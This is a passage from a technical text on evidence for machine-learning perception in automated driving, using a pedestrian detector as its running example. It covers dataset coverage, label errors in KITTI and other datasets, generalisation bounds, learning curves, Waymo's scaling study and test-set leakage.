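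The methods gave some results for tables of numbers and for images, but not for speech converted into embeddings. Ideally each method would measure one influence factor, but none isolated even a subset of them. An engineer therefore can't tell from a poor score whether the operating domain is badly defined, the collection is skewed or something else is wrong with the data. Galibert and colleagues call the information "fuzzy" and say that it needs rigorous expert analysis. They still consider the results encouraging, and dismissed few of the methods.

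They recommend that developers use the operating domain to decide what data to collect, then use the trained network's errors to decide where to collect more. This will reveal weaknesses that nobody listed, but data that developers add after looking at the errors cannot also serve as an independent test.

Stefani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the literature still had no complete process for showing both properties. They propose checking the proportions of each parameter first and the combinations second, because adding data to correct the proportions also changes which combinations are present.

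### A table with no empty boxes

SMIRK's test images follow a grid, so a coverage table of figures, walking speeds and directions would have few or no empty cells. The table would still not reveal the detector's weakness at the edge of the image, because position in the image is not one of the table's features. Adding that feature would have exposed the weakness, but developers usually learn which feature to add from the failures.

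Coverage doesn't measure variety inside a box. Every "child" box in SMIRK's test data contains the same simulated child, and coverage would stay the same if developers added ten thousand more images of that child or images of a hundred different children. Developers can check the uniformity hypothesis by splitting a box. Suppose the box for children crossing by day holds 300 encounters with 6 misses, all among the 60 children in dark coats. The miss rate is 2% for the whole box but 10% for dark coats, so developers need separate boxes for different clothing.

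Coverage also does not depend on whether the network's answers are right. A detector that missed every pedestrian would have the same coverage as a perfect one, because developers calculate it only from the tags on the test images. If those tags are as loose as Patel and Jung's label for rain, a table can mark rain as covered when it was not raining in any of the images.

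## Accuracy of labels

A tester counts a pedestrian as missed when an annotator marked a person and the detector found nothing there, so annotation errors can make the count wrong. Simulated images largely avoid this problem, but for recordings of real streets, someone has to decide what was in the scene.

### How people and software make labels

For a camera image, annotators draw a rectangle around each object and choose a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". For lidar, they fit a three-dimensional box to the cloud of measured points. Developers of automated cars often send short recordings to specialist companies for labeling and check some of the labels.

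Some projects break labelling into small questions. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a public driving dataset. Annotators first drew boxes around every human they could find. Others then saw one box at a time and answered whether it contained a real human and what the person was doing. At least eleven people answered each question, and their answers gave a soft label, the probability that the box contains a pedestrian.

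Because labelling by hand is slow, many developers let a network label the data first. This network runs offline, so it can be too large for a car's computer and can use later frames of a recording as well as earlier ones. Abbaspour and colleagues describe pipelines in which another program checks these labels for errors. They warn that human review is slow because the labelling network's errors are unpredictable.

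Reviewers also tend to accept the labels they are shown. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people classify the same objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion made people choose that class more often, by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects and 6 points in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but had no such effect in KITTI.

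### What goes wrong

- A missing object has no label at all.
- A misplaced box is too large, too small or in the wrong position.
- A wrong class is, for example, a van labelled as a car.
- A timing error occurs when the label and the sensor data describe different moments.
- An ambiguous case has no single correct answer, such as a dark shape that may be a person. Annotators who decide from context, for instance because the shape is on a crossing, can build a confounder into the labels.

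Some labels are right for one sensor and wrong for another. *AutoVDC* (2025), which describes a tool for cleaning image datasets, found boxes in KITTI around objects that were almost completely hidden from the camera but may have been present in the three-dimensional scene.

Timing errors are hard to see. A rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds for one sweep, but all boxes in the sweep have the same timestamp. During a sweep, a car at 30 metres per second moves three metres, a cyclist at 6 metres per second moves 60 centimetres, and a pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) calculated where the boxes of moving objects should have been in ten sequences from each of three datasets. Some labels were up to 2.5 metres off, mostly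 along the direction of travel. The error grew with speed and was no smaller for nearby objects. They chose the fastest sequences from one dataset, Argoverse 2, so its typical error is probably smaller.

Other disagreements come from how a label is defined. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a method that estimates a vehicle's size from images. The method's widths and heights differed from the labels in Waymo's public dataset partly because it gave factory dimensions, while the labels could include mirrors and antennas. Either definition is reasonable, but a car passing close to a parked van needs the width that includes mirrors.

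*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) lists 18 recurring kinds of error in the car industry, including ambiguous instructions and annotators who do not know what the labels are for.

### Errors in the training labels

Random errors in training labels often do little harm. If annotators occasionally label a bin as a pedestrian, the many correct labels outweigh the mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, cite earlier research that found networks fairly robust to such errors, but they did not test this themselves.

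Systematic omissions do more damage than random ones. Detectors usually learn to treat any region without a box as background, so if annotators consistently leave out people who are far away or half hidden, the network gets many examples in which such people count as background.

*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) shows how much missing labels can matter. It used Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, to label everyday photographs. With a low confidence threshold, the network labelled 90% of the objects that people had marked, but three quarters of its boxes matched no human label. With a high threshold, 97% of its boxes were right, but it labelled only 21% of the objects. A detector trained on the low-threshold labels reached a mean average precision of 0.64, compared with 0.31 for one trained on the high-threshold labels.

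KITTI's labels leave out many small and hidden objects, partly because the dataset marks some regions as "don't care" instead of labelling everything in them. In a 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues, three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels scored between 65 and 79 on those labels but only about 27 on new labels that included the omitted objects. Grounding DINO, which had not been fitted to KITTI, rose from 29 to 39 and overtook all three, although Penquitt and colleagues say that the ranking of detectors stays largely stable when labels improve.

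### What wrong test labels hide

Suppose a detector only has to say whether a cropped image shows a pedestrian. Let e be the probability that the detector is wrong and η the probability that the label is wrong. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the test records an error whenever exactly one of the two is wrong:

measured error = e(1 − η) + η(1 − e)

For a detector that is wrong 0.1% of the time and labels that are wrong 1% of the time, this gives

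0.001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 1.1%

so the detector appears eleven times worse than it is. A perfect detector would score 1.0%, and one with twice as many errors would score 1.2%.

If testers knew η exactly, they could solve the formula for e:

e = (measured error − η) / (1 − 2η)

But if they know only that η lies between 0.9% and 1.1%, the detector's true error could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. Even establishing that range for η would require carefully checking about 38,000 randomly chosen labels.

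Re-examining only the cases where detector and label disagree takes less work. In 100,000 crops there would be about 1,098 of these, 999 from label errors and 99 from detector errors. The review would miss only one label error, in a crop where the detector made the same mistake.

Reviewing disagreements between the detector and the labels works only if their errors are independent, and both people and networks find small, dark or half-hidden figures difficult. Suppose a set of recordings contains 10,000 pedestrians, and neither the annotators nor the detector noticed 100 of them behind parked cars. If the detector finds the other 9,900, the measured miss rate is zero, although the true rate is 1%, and the missed pedestrians produce no disagreements to review. A better detector that found these 100 would have them counted as false detections, and its developers might raise the confidence threshold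 until it stopped reporting them.

Labels and detectors sometimes fail on the same pedestrians. The 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues identified 330 pedestrians whose original KITTI label was missing or badly placed. One detector found 186 of them and another found 260, so a review that looked only at the detector's output would have missed 44% of these label errors with the first detector and 21% with the second. When the study included smaller pedestrians, the share missed rose to as much as 66%. Automatic labelling could increase this overlap if the labelling network and the car's detector learned from the same data.

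Training and test labels can also share timing errors. Justo Miro and colleagues shifted Argoverse 2's test labels at random by realistic distances, and one detector's score fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a larger drop than its 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector. But the real errors are mostly in one direction, and the boxes tend to be too far forward. A detector trained on such labels could learn the offset and then match test labels that have the same offset.

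### Audits of existing datasets

Northcutt and colleagues audited ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. A program used a network's predictions to flag suspicious labels. Five paid online workers then judged each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The error rate averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These figures are lower limits because nobody checked the labels that the program did not flag.

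In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. Most of the workers who checked these labels agreed with a program's suggested replacement in only 1,428 cases. In the others, several labels fitted, neither the original nor the suggested label fitted, or the workers disagreed. Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked overall. On the mislabelled images, however, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and were right less often, apparently because they had learned the annotators' systematic errors.

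Labels in driving data have more serious gaps. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, examined labels from commercial companies. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft, including unlabelled moving vehicles within 20 metres of the car. They found 24 unlabelled objects in a 15-second scene from their own organisation, but that scene had already failed an audit, so it may be worse than average. They also describe a motorcycle near the car, visible for less than a second, that both the labelling company and the first internal audit missed.

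KITTI shows how much the result depends on what counts as an error. Besides *AutoVDC* and the two studies by Penquitt and colleagues, *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a manual relabelling of 97 images.

| Audit of KITTI | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penquitt and colleagues, 2025 | All pedestrians with a missing or badly placed box | 862, against 896 original labels |
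| Penquitt and colleagues, 2025 | Only clear cases at least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions | 206 |
| Penquitt and colleagues, 2026 | All visible objects without a label, in 600 random images | 41.5% of objects |
| Penquitt and colleagues, 2026 | Only clear cases at least 40 pixels tall without a label | 961, or 2.4% of the original number of labels |
| *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* | All boxes in 97 images | 566 boxes became 955 |
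| *AutoVDC* | Existing labels flagged by software | 39 wrong |

A developer could quote a label error rate of 2.4% or 41.5% for the same dataset. For a braking system, the relevant figure is the share of people close enough to affect braking who have no label. Even under the strictest rules of the 2025 study, 42 clearly visible pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall had no bounding box.

Automatic labels can be as precise as human ones. In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), twelve experienced annotators relabelled five Waymo recordings three times, and their boxes matched the official labels about as well as automatic boxes did. But the comparison left out human boxes that had no counterpart in the official labels, so it showed little about missed objects. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) reports that a later labelling network outperformed humans on Waymo data.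 The results for training are less encouraging. On BDD, the driving dataset in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, detectors trained on automatic labels fell furthest behind those trained on human labels.

### Evidence that labels are accurate enough

When two people label the same data, developers can measure how well the labels agree. For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *LATTE* (2019), which describes a lidar labelling tool, reports an average IoU of 84.5% over 452 pairs of annotations. For two boxes around a 4.5-metre car that differ only in position along its length, this IoU corresponds to a shift of 38 centimetres.

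Raw agreement is misleading for classes when one of them is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 crops as pedestrians but agree on only 10. They give the same answer for 98% of the crops, but chance alone would produce 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

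Double annotation can also give an estimate of how many objects both annotators missed. If one annotator marks 90 pedestrians, the other marks 80, and 72 pedestrians are marked by both, the second annotator found 80% of those the first found. If the second annotator found 80% of all pedestrians, there are 80 / 0.8 = 100 in total. The two annotators found 98 between them, so they both missed about two. This estimate is too low if some pedestrians are hard for everyone to see, or if the instructions tell both annotators to ignore distant people.

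Experts can estimate a dataset's error rate, with confidence limits, by checking a random sample. They have to sample whole images, because checking only existing boxes would not reveal objects that were never labelled. Penquitt and colleagues did this in 2026 and estimated KITTI's error rate at 41.5%, plus or minus 1.3 points. That margin corresponds to about 5,500 independent objects, but the objects came from only 600 images, so the real uncertainty is larger. Their new labels still missed 11.6% of the visible objects.

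Developers can set stricter rules for the objects that matter most, such as pedestrians within SMIRK's 50 metres. The most careful procedure in the 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues took almost four minutes of annotators' time per box. At that rate, 10,000 pedestrians would take about 640 hours, which may be feasible for a test set but not for all the training data. In the same study, low-quality relabelling introduced more errors than it removed.

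An independent sensor can reveal errors that annotators and the detector share. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) uses a reference vehicle whose dimensions and position the researchers had measured accurately. In 447 frames, even the manual labels did not agree perfectly with these measurements. Similarly, developers who stage encounters with pedestrians in low sun could have the actors carry position trackers. The test set would then include each actor's position even in frames where glare hides them from both the camera and the annotator.

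## How much training data is enough

Careful labelling is slow, so developers must decide when to stop adding images to the training set. They can use learning theory to calculate how much data they need, or extrapolate from the network's results on smaller datasets. They can also collect data for each important slice (a subset such as pedestrians at night) until the network's results on that slice stop improving.

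### Bounds from learning theory

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new samples than on the samples it learned from. In plain form,

true error ≤ training error + a term that shrinks with more samples and grows with the model's complexity

The classical version measures complexity by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of samples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane have a VC dimension of 3. A line can split three points, if they are not in a row, into any two groups, but no four points allow this. EASA gives the bound on the gap between true and training error as

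gap < √( (d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

where d is the VC dimension, N the number of training samples and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails because the samples happened to be unusual.

With δ at 5% and N at 110,000, roughly the size of SMIRK's training set, the gap is at most 3.1 percentage points for a simple model with d = 10. That bound might be useful, but no model that simple can find a pedestrian in an image. The VC dimension of common neural networks is at least roughly the number of their adjustable values, so d is about a million even for a small network.

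| Independent training images | Largest gap for d = 1 million |
|---|---|
| 110,000 | No result, because N is too small for the formula |
| 10 million | 55 points |
| 100 million | 23 points |
| 1 billion | 8.7 points |
| 124 billion | 1 point |

A camera running at 30 frames per second would take 131 years to record 124 billion images, and most of them would be nearly identical to the images just before and after them.

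The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every kind of data, including images labelled by coin toss. A large network can memorise 110,000 such labels, which gives it zero training error, but it will still be wrong about half the time on new images. Any bound that depends only on the type of network and the number of samples must therefore allow a gap of about 50 percentage points between training and test error. The same network may do very well on properly labelled pedestrians, but the bound does not depend on how the images were labelled.

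PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") do use it. Developers choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's adjustable values, before they look at the training data. Training then gives them a second distribution, centred on the trained values. A common version of the bound is

true error ≤ training error + √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, the measure that Stefani and colleagues used to compare a dataset with its target. Both errors are averages over networks drawn at random from the second distribution, so the result does not apply directly to the one network installed in a car.

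With the same 110,000 samples, the extra term is 48 percentage points if the KL divergence is 50,000, 15 points if it is 5,000, and 4.8 points if it is 500. The bound no longer depends directly on the number of adjustable values, so a very large network can have a useful bound if the prior was already close to the trained network.

Developers can get a good prior by training on half the data, then calculate the bound on the other half. The less the second half changes the network, the smaller KL becomes. If it changes nothing, KL is zero and the extra term is 0.9 points for 55,000 samples. But then the second half has only been used to measure a finished network, and an ordinary test on those samples would give a slightly tighter limit of 0.5 points.

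Both kinds of bound also assume that the samples are independent and drawn from the conditions of use, and SMIRK's video frames do not meet this assumption. If the frames came from about 1,000 separate walks and each walk counted once, the gap for the simple model with d = 10 would rise from 3 points to 24. A bound calculated from images of adults would also not cover children.

### What aviation regulators ask for

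Under objective LM-04 of EASA's concept paper, applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The applicant states how large a gap to tolerate between the model's error on training data and on unseen data, and with what probability the real gap may exceed that size. The applicant later checks the bound on the test set.

In the same passage, EASA concedes that bounds calculated for neural networks are usually too loose unless the applicant has an impractical amount of data, though it does not rule out sharper bounds in the near future. The later check on the test set would not show that a bound is too loose, because almost any test result is consistent with a gap of up to 55 points.

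EASA mentions compressing the network into a simpler one, which can tighten the bound. In the meantime, applicants can derive a bound from test results. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity, but it requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

Some bounds measure a network's complexity by a norm, the overall size of its adjustable values, instead of by how many there are. Galibert and colleagues warn in their MLEAP report that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used one of them to choose between networks could systematically pick those that do worse on new data.

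EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the proposed issue splits LM-04 into one objective for a bound stated in advance and another for a bound checked afterwards. Christensen and colleagues consider the theoretical bounds still too loose to meet the first objective for large networks.

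Christensen and colleagues' own systems avoid the problem because the developers can check every input. HCAS and VCAS are experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and they learn to reproduce a finite table of situations and correct advice. Each of the 40 HCAS networks has 53,792 possible inputs, and each of the nine VCAS networks has 4,053,465. They trained the networks on all of these inputs, compared every output with the table, and stored the inputs that each network got wrong in a small lookup table that overrides it. On average, the networks alone were right on 99.65% of inputs for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS, and the combined systems were right on every input.

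For these systems, enough training data means every point in the table, and the aim is to memorise them. The guarantee covers only those points. The software rounds any situation between two points to the nearest one, and this version of HCAS assumes a single fixed speed for both aircraft. A camera-based detector has no such table, since even a 32 by 32 pixel grey image with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions.

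### Extrapolating from smaller datasets

A learning curve shows how the error of a network falls as its training set grows. Developers train the same design on, say, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 images, measure each version on the same separate images, and fit a curve such as

error(n) = E + B / n^β

where n is the number of training images, β controls how quickly the error falls, and E is a floor that more data of the same kind will not remove. They can then solve for the n that should bring the error down to a target.

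Only the training data should vary between the points on the curve. The comparison between VCAS and HCAS shows how misleading the results can be when other things vary too. In trials of different network designs, the VCAS networks had a median share of wrong outputs ten to a hundred times lower than the HCAS networks, which Christensen and colleagues attribute partly to a training set 75 times larger. But HCAS also has a harder task, because it has to handle angles that jump from 180 to −180 degrees. In the finished systems, the VCAS networks were wrong on a larger share of their inputs, on average, than the HCAS networks.

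The floor is the hardest part to estimate. In this invented example, two curves agree almost exactly over the sizes that the developers have tried:

| Training images | Miss rate with no floor | Miss rate with a floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 40,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 80,000 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 1.5 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 8 million | 0.5% | 1.3% |

A miss rate of 3.4% measured on 2,000 independent encounters has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the developers cannot tell the curves apart. The first curve meets a 1% limit at 1.5 million images, but the second never does. Extrapolating to 160,000 images, twice the largest dataset tried, is fairly safe here because the curves still differ by only about 0.2 points. Extrapolating to twenty times the largest dataset depends almost entirely on the assumed floor on the miss rate.

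Training also varies from run to run, so Christensen and colleagues trained each of their designs five times. A learning curve with a single run at each size may show a dip or a plateau that is due to chance.

### Waymo's scaling study

The robotaxi company Waymo has run a much larger experiment of this kind. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks with 900,000 to 118 million parameters each. The networks predict how vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around a car will move, and plan the car's own path. They receive positions, speeds and road layouts from a separate perception system, so the results are only weak evidence of how much data a camera detector needs.

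The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. Waymo cut 59.8 million recordings of 30 seconds each into 541 million training examples. Each example covers 16 seconds and a new one starts every 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring examples overlap heavily and far fewer than 541 million are independent.

For each of seven computing budgets, Baniodeh and colleagues looked for the combination of network size and number of examples that gave the lowest loss, the quantity that training minimises. The best network size grew with the computing budget C as C^0.63 (±0.08), and the best number of examples as C^0.44 (±0.06). With ten times the budget, the best network size is therefore about 4.3 times larger, and the best number of examples about 2.8 times larger.

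These exponents describe how to divide a given amount of computing between network size and data. They don't show how quickly the error falls as data are added, so a developer cannot use the 0.44 to work out how many examples a target error requires. The study's main curves plot loss against computing as the network and the data grow together. A curve for a network of fixed size would flatten sooner.

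The loss fell with more computing, and a curve that levels off towards a constant fitted significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero. Baniodeh and colleagues do not know why the loss levels off. People's movements may be partly unpredictable, the perception system may pass on too little information, or the dataset may be too small or its examples too similar. More varied driving data would help only with the problems in the dataset. They also warn that establishing a power law for their measures of distance error would take a study over many more orders of magnitude of computing.

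They also tested the networks in a simulator, on 30-second scenarios chosen to be interesting and varied. The number of failed scenarios fell as the computing budget grew, again towards a constant. This is better evidence than a falling loss, because the simulated car's decisions affected the situations it faced next. But a scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures could therefore fall because fewer cars lagged far behind the human driver, with no change in collisions. A safety argument would need a separate curve for collisions and a way to convert failures in selected scenarios into a rate per mile.

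### One slice at a time

Baniodeh and colleagues found that the loss fell at different speeds for the car itself, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Each of these losses is an average over many situations. An event that happens once in a million miles would appear about six times in Waymo's 5.6 million miles, so how well the network learned to handle it would barely affect any of the averages.

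The same happens with a pedestrian detector. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a child at night, and the detector misses 40% of these children and 1% of everyone else. The developers then double their training data by recording more ordinary driving.

| | Before | After doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Children at night | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Average | 1.04% | 1.03% |

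The standard error of the average over 10,000 test encounters is 0.1 points, ten times the improvement, so the developers would see a flat curve. They might conclude that they had enough data, even though the detector still missed almost a third of children at night and was still improving.

To avoid this, developers plot the miss rate against the number of training encounters separately for each slice that matters for safety. If 100,000 encounters include 100 with children at night, doubling that slice takes 100 more. Ordinary driving would yield them only after another 100,000 encounters, but staged recordings could supply them in days. If each doubling cuts the miss rate by a quarter, reducing it from 40% to 5% takes a total of about 15,000 encounters with children at night. Collecting that many through ordinary driving would take about 15 million encounters of all kinds.

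A slice is saturated when more data of that kind no longer lowers its miss rate. Confirming this takes a large test set. Measured on 200 independent encounters, a miss rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so an improvement from 5% to 4% would probably look like a plateau. Developers also have to recheck the other slices each time they add data, because many extra night images can make the detector worse by day.

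Even a real plateau can have several causes, which call for different remedies:

- The new recordings repeat the old ones, for instance by showing the same child again. Recordings of different people and places would show whether this is the cause.
- The network is too small to learn the slice along with everything else. Training a larger one on the same data would show this.
- The labels are inconsistent. Annotators can relabel a sample and check how often they agree.
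- The camera does not capture the information. If people looking at the images cannot find a backlit pedestrian either, the system needs another sensor or a narrower operating domain.

### Use in a safety argument

The developers of a detector like SMIRK might claim that they have enough images of children in low sun. Bounds from learning theory cannot yet support this claim for a network of useful size. Such bounds could become tight enough, but a PAC-Bayes bound that relies on held-back data is already close to an ordinary test.

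Developers can use a learning curve to forecast the miss rate when deciding whether to pay for 20,000 more encounters or 200,000. Once they have collected the data and retrained the network, they can measure the miss rate directly, and the forecast adds nothing to the claim. If the measured rate is much worse than the forecast, the new data or their labels probably differ from the old in some way.

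A levelled-off learning curve for a slice supports only the claim that more data of the same kind would not have made the detector noticeably better. That has some value in a safety argument, because British safety law, for example, expects companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. But it does not show that the detector is good enough. The miss rate on one slice can level off at 3% when the limit is 1%, while the rate on another meets its limit and is still falling. Only the second slice has enough training data for its purpose, and the evidence for that is its result on a test set that was not used to draw the curves.

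## Independence of the test set

A test result is a fair estimate of a network's failure rate only if the test samples had no influence on the network. If developers finalize the network before drawing the samples, the samples may happen to be easy or hard, but the estimate is right on average. If the samples have influenced the network, it will usually do better on them than on new ones, so the measured failure rate will be too low.

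Leakage, the influence of test data on the network's development, can occur when the training set contains near-copies of test samples or when developers change the network in response to test results.

### The same street in both sets

Suppose developers record video at ten images a second and randomly assign 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing. About 96% of the test images will then be within a tenth of a second of a training image. Assigning whole clips avoids most of this, but two clips from one drive still show the same weather and often the same parked cars. Assigning whole drives avoids that too, but the car may go down the same street again on another day.

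*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) measured how much it matters for online mapping that training and test sets share streets. In online mapping, a network uses a car's sensors to draw the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car without a stored map. Researchers mostly use two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, which keep each recording within one set. But nuScenes covers only about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore, so its cars passed the same places many times.

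Lilja and colleagues redivided the data by location and retrained the networks. They drew the regions by hand so that each set had a similar mix of neighbourhoods and, in nuScenes, of weather and times of day. The scores below are for MapTRv2, one of the leading networks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test samples within 5 m of a training sample, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
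| The same after the split by location | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Score, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Score, split by location within the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Score, tested in other cities (average of several splits) | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Splitting the data by location lowered the scores of the tested networks by more than 35 points on average on nuScenes and by 12 on Argoverse 2.

The networks' drawings are evidence that they had memorised places. One network trained on the original split drew a side road that was not visible in any of its images, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. It uses images from a single moment, so it could not have got these details from earlier in the drive. A network of the same design trained on the new split did not draw them.

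The overlap also exaggerated the benefit of more training data. When Lilja and colleagues trained on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives, MapTRv2 gained up to 24.9 points on the original split and at most 0.7 on the new one. A learning curve drawn on the original split would have been a strong but misleading argument for collecting more images of the same streets.

Online mapping is an extreme case because the correct answer depends only on the place. The original splits are fairer for detecting moving objects, since the same vehicle is unlikely to be in the same position in both the training and test sets. But a pedestrian detector can still learn that a particular post on a particular corner is not a person, so its false detection rate on familiar streets may underestimate the rate on other streets.

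### Leakage in other fields

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their survey as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But they also count test sets drawn from the wrong population as leakage, so not all of these papers had leakage in the narrower sense.

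Sharing patients between the training and test sets causes the same problem as sharing streets. One medical imaging study split tissue images from the same patient between the two sets. The study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but it tested the network on patients whose other images were in the training set.

Another common mistake is to prepare the data before splitting it into training and test sets. If developers copy rare night images to balance the data and then split it, copies of the same image can end up in both sets. Four papers in leading political science journals claimed that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a far older statistical method. One filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two misused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth gave the model proxies for the outcome.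 When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were no longer substantially better.

Nobody could have found any of these errors by reading the papers. An assessor of a safety argument likewise needs the list of which recordings went into which set, and the code that prepared the recordings. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers explain why each type of leakage did not occur. They admit that the form cannot stop anyone from making a false claim, and that checking the answers requires the code and data.

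Kapoor and Narayanan accept test samples that depend on the training data when the claim is about situations that depend on it in the same way. A shuttle bus that will only drive one fixed route can be trained and tested on that route, although its developers should still test on later days with different traffic. A car sold across a country needs testing on streets that are not in its training data.

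### Choosing versions by their test score

Suppose developers test 20 versions of a pedestrian detector on the same 299 independent encounters, and each version has a true miss rate of exactly 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing without a miss. If their misses are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes, and the developers may believe it is better than the others. Similar versions tend to miss the same people, which lowers this chance. With 597 encounters, the chance that at least one version passes falls below 5%.

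This correction works only if the developers choose all 20 versions before the first test. Usually they build the second version after seeing what the first one missed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) shows how misleading the results can become. The experiment used 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin toss. A simulated analyst picked 500 columns of numbers that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. No classifier can be expected to be right more than half the time on new data of this kind, but this one scored over 63% on the test set.

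Their remedy, called a reusable holdout, is a program that stands between the developers and the test set:

1. The developers submit a version, and the program calculates its score on both the training set and the test set.
2. If the scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the developers learn only that it is about right.
3. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the test score with some random noise and deducts one from a budget.
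4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With independent samples, the program can answer a very large number of questions accurately, provided that few of them draw on the budget. In the coin-toss experiment, it reported scores within about four percentage points of the true values.

Four points is far too coarse for a detector that may miss only 1% of pedestrians. The number of test samples needed grows in proportion to

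ln(m/β) / τ²

where m is the number of questions, β the permitted chance of a wrong answer, and τ the permitted error. For 100 questions, a 5% chance and an error of half a percentage point, this is already about 304,000, before multiplying by a constant and by a factor that grows with the budget. A detector is also usually much better on its training images than on new ones, so almost every question would cost part of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate need not come from the training set, so developers could use a development set for it instead.

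### ImageNet, rebuilt

Researchers have compared their networks on the same public test sets for years, which one would expect to inflate the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another widely used collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested existing networks on the new images.

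Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain only about one point, because the new ImageNet set has 10,000 images. To separate the remaining causes, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the error on the old set S and on the new set S′ into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

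L_D and L_D′ are the errors on the whole populations of images that the two sets come from. The first bracket is the effect of tuning networks to the old test set, the second is the effect of the difference between the populations, and the third is the effect of chance.

The newest networks lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, although developers had chosen them after the longest series of comparisons on the old ones. If tuning were the main cause of the drop, these networks should have lost the most. The order of the networks hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had already concluded that tuning on the test error had not caused overfitting on CIFAR-10.

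Recht and colleagues instead blame small differences in how people selected the images. Paid workers had judged whether each candidate image showed the right object. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from these candidates, varying how many workers had selected the images.

| Average share of workers who selected an image | Change in average accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
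| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average share of 71%, very close to that of the set with the largest fall, so this share cannot be the whole explanation. Recht and colleagues do not know which features made the new images harder, and they cannot rule out that reuse lowered the accuracy of all networks by about the same amount, which would leave their order unchanged.

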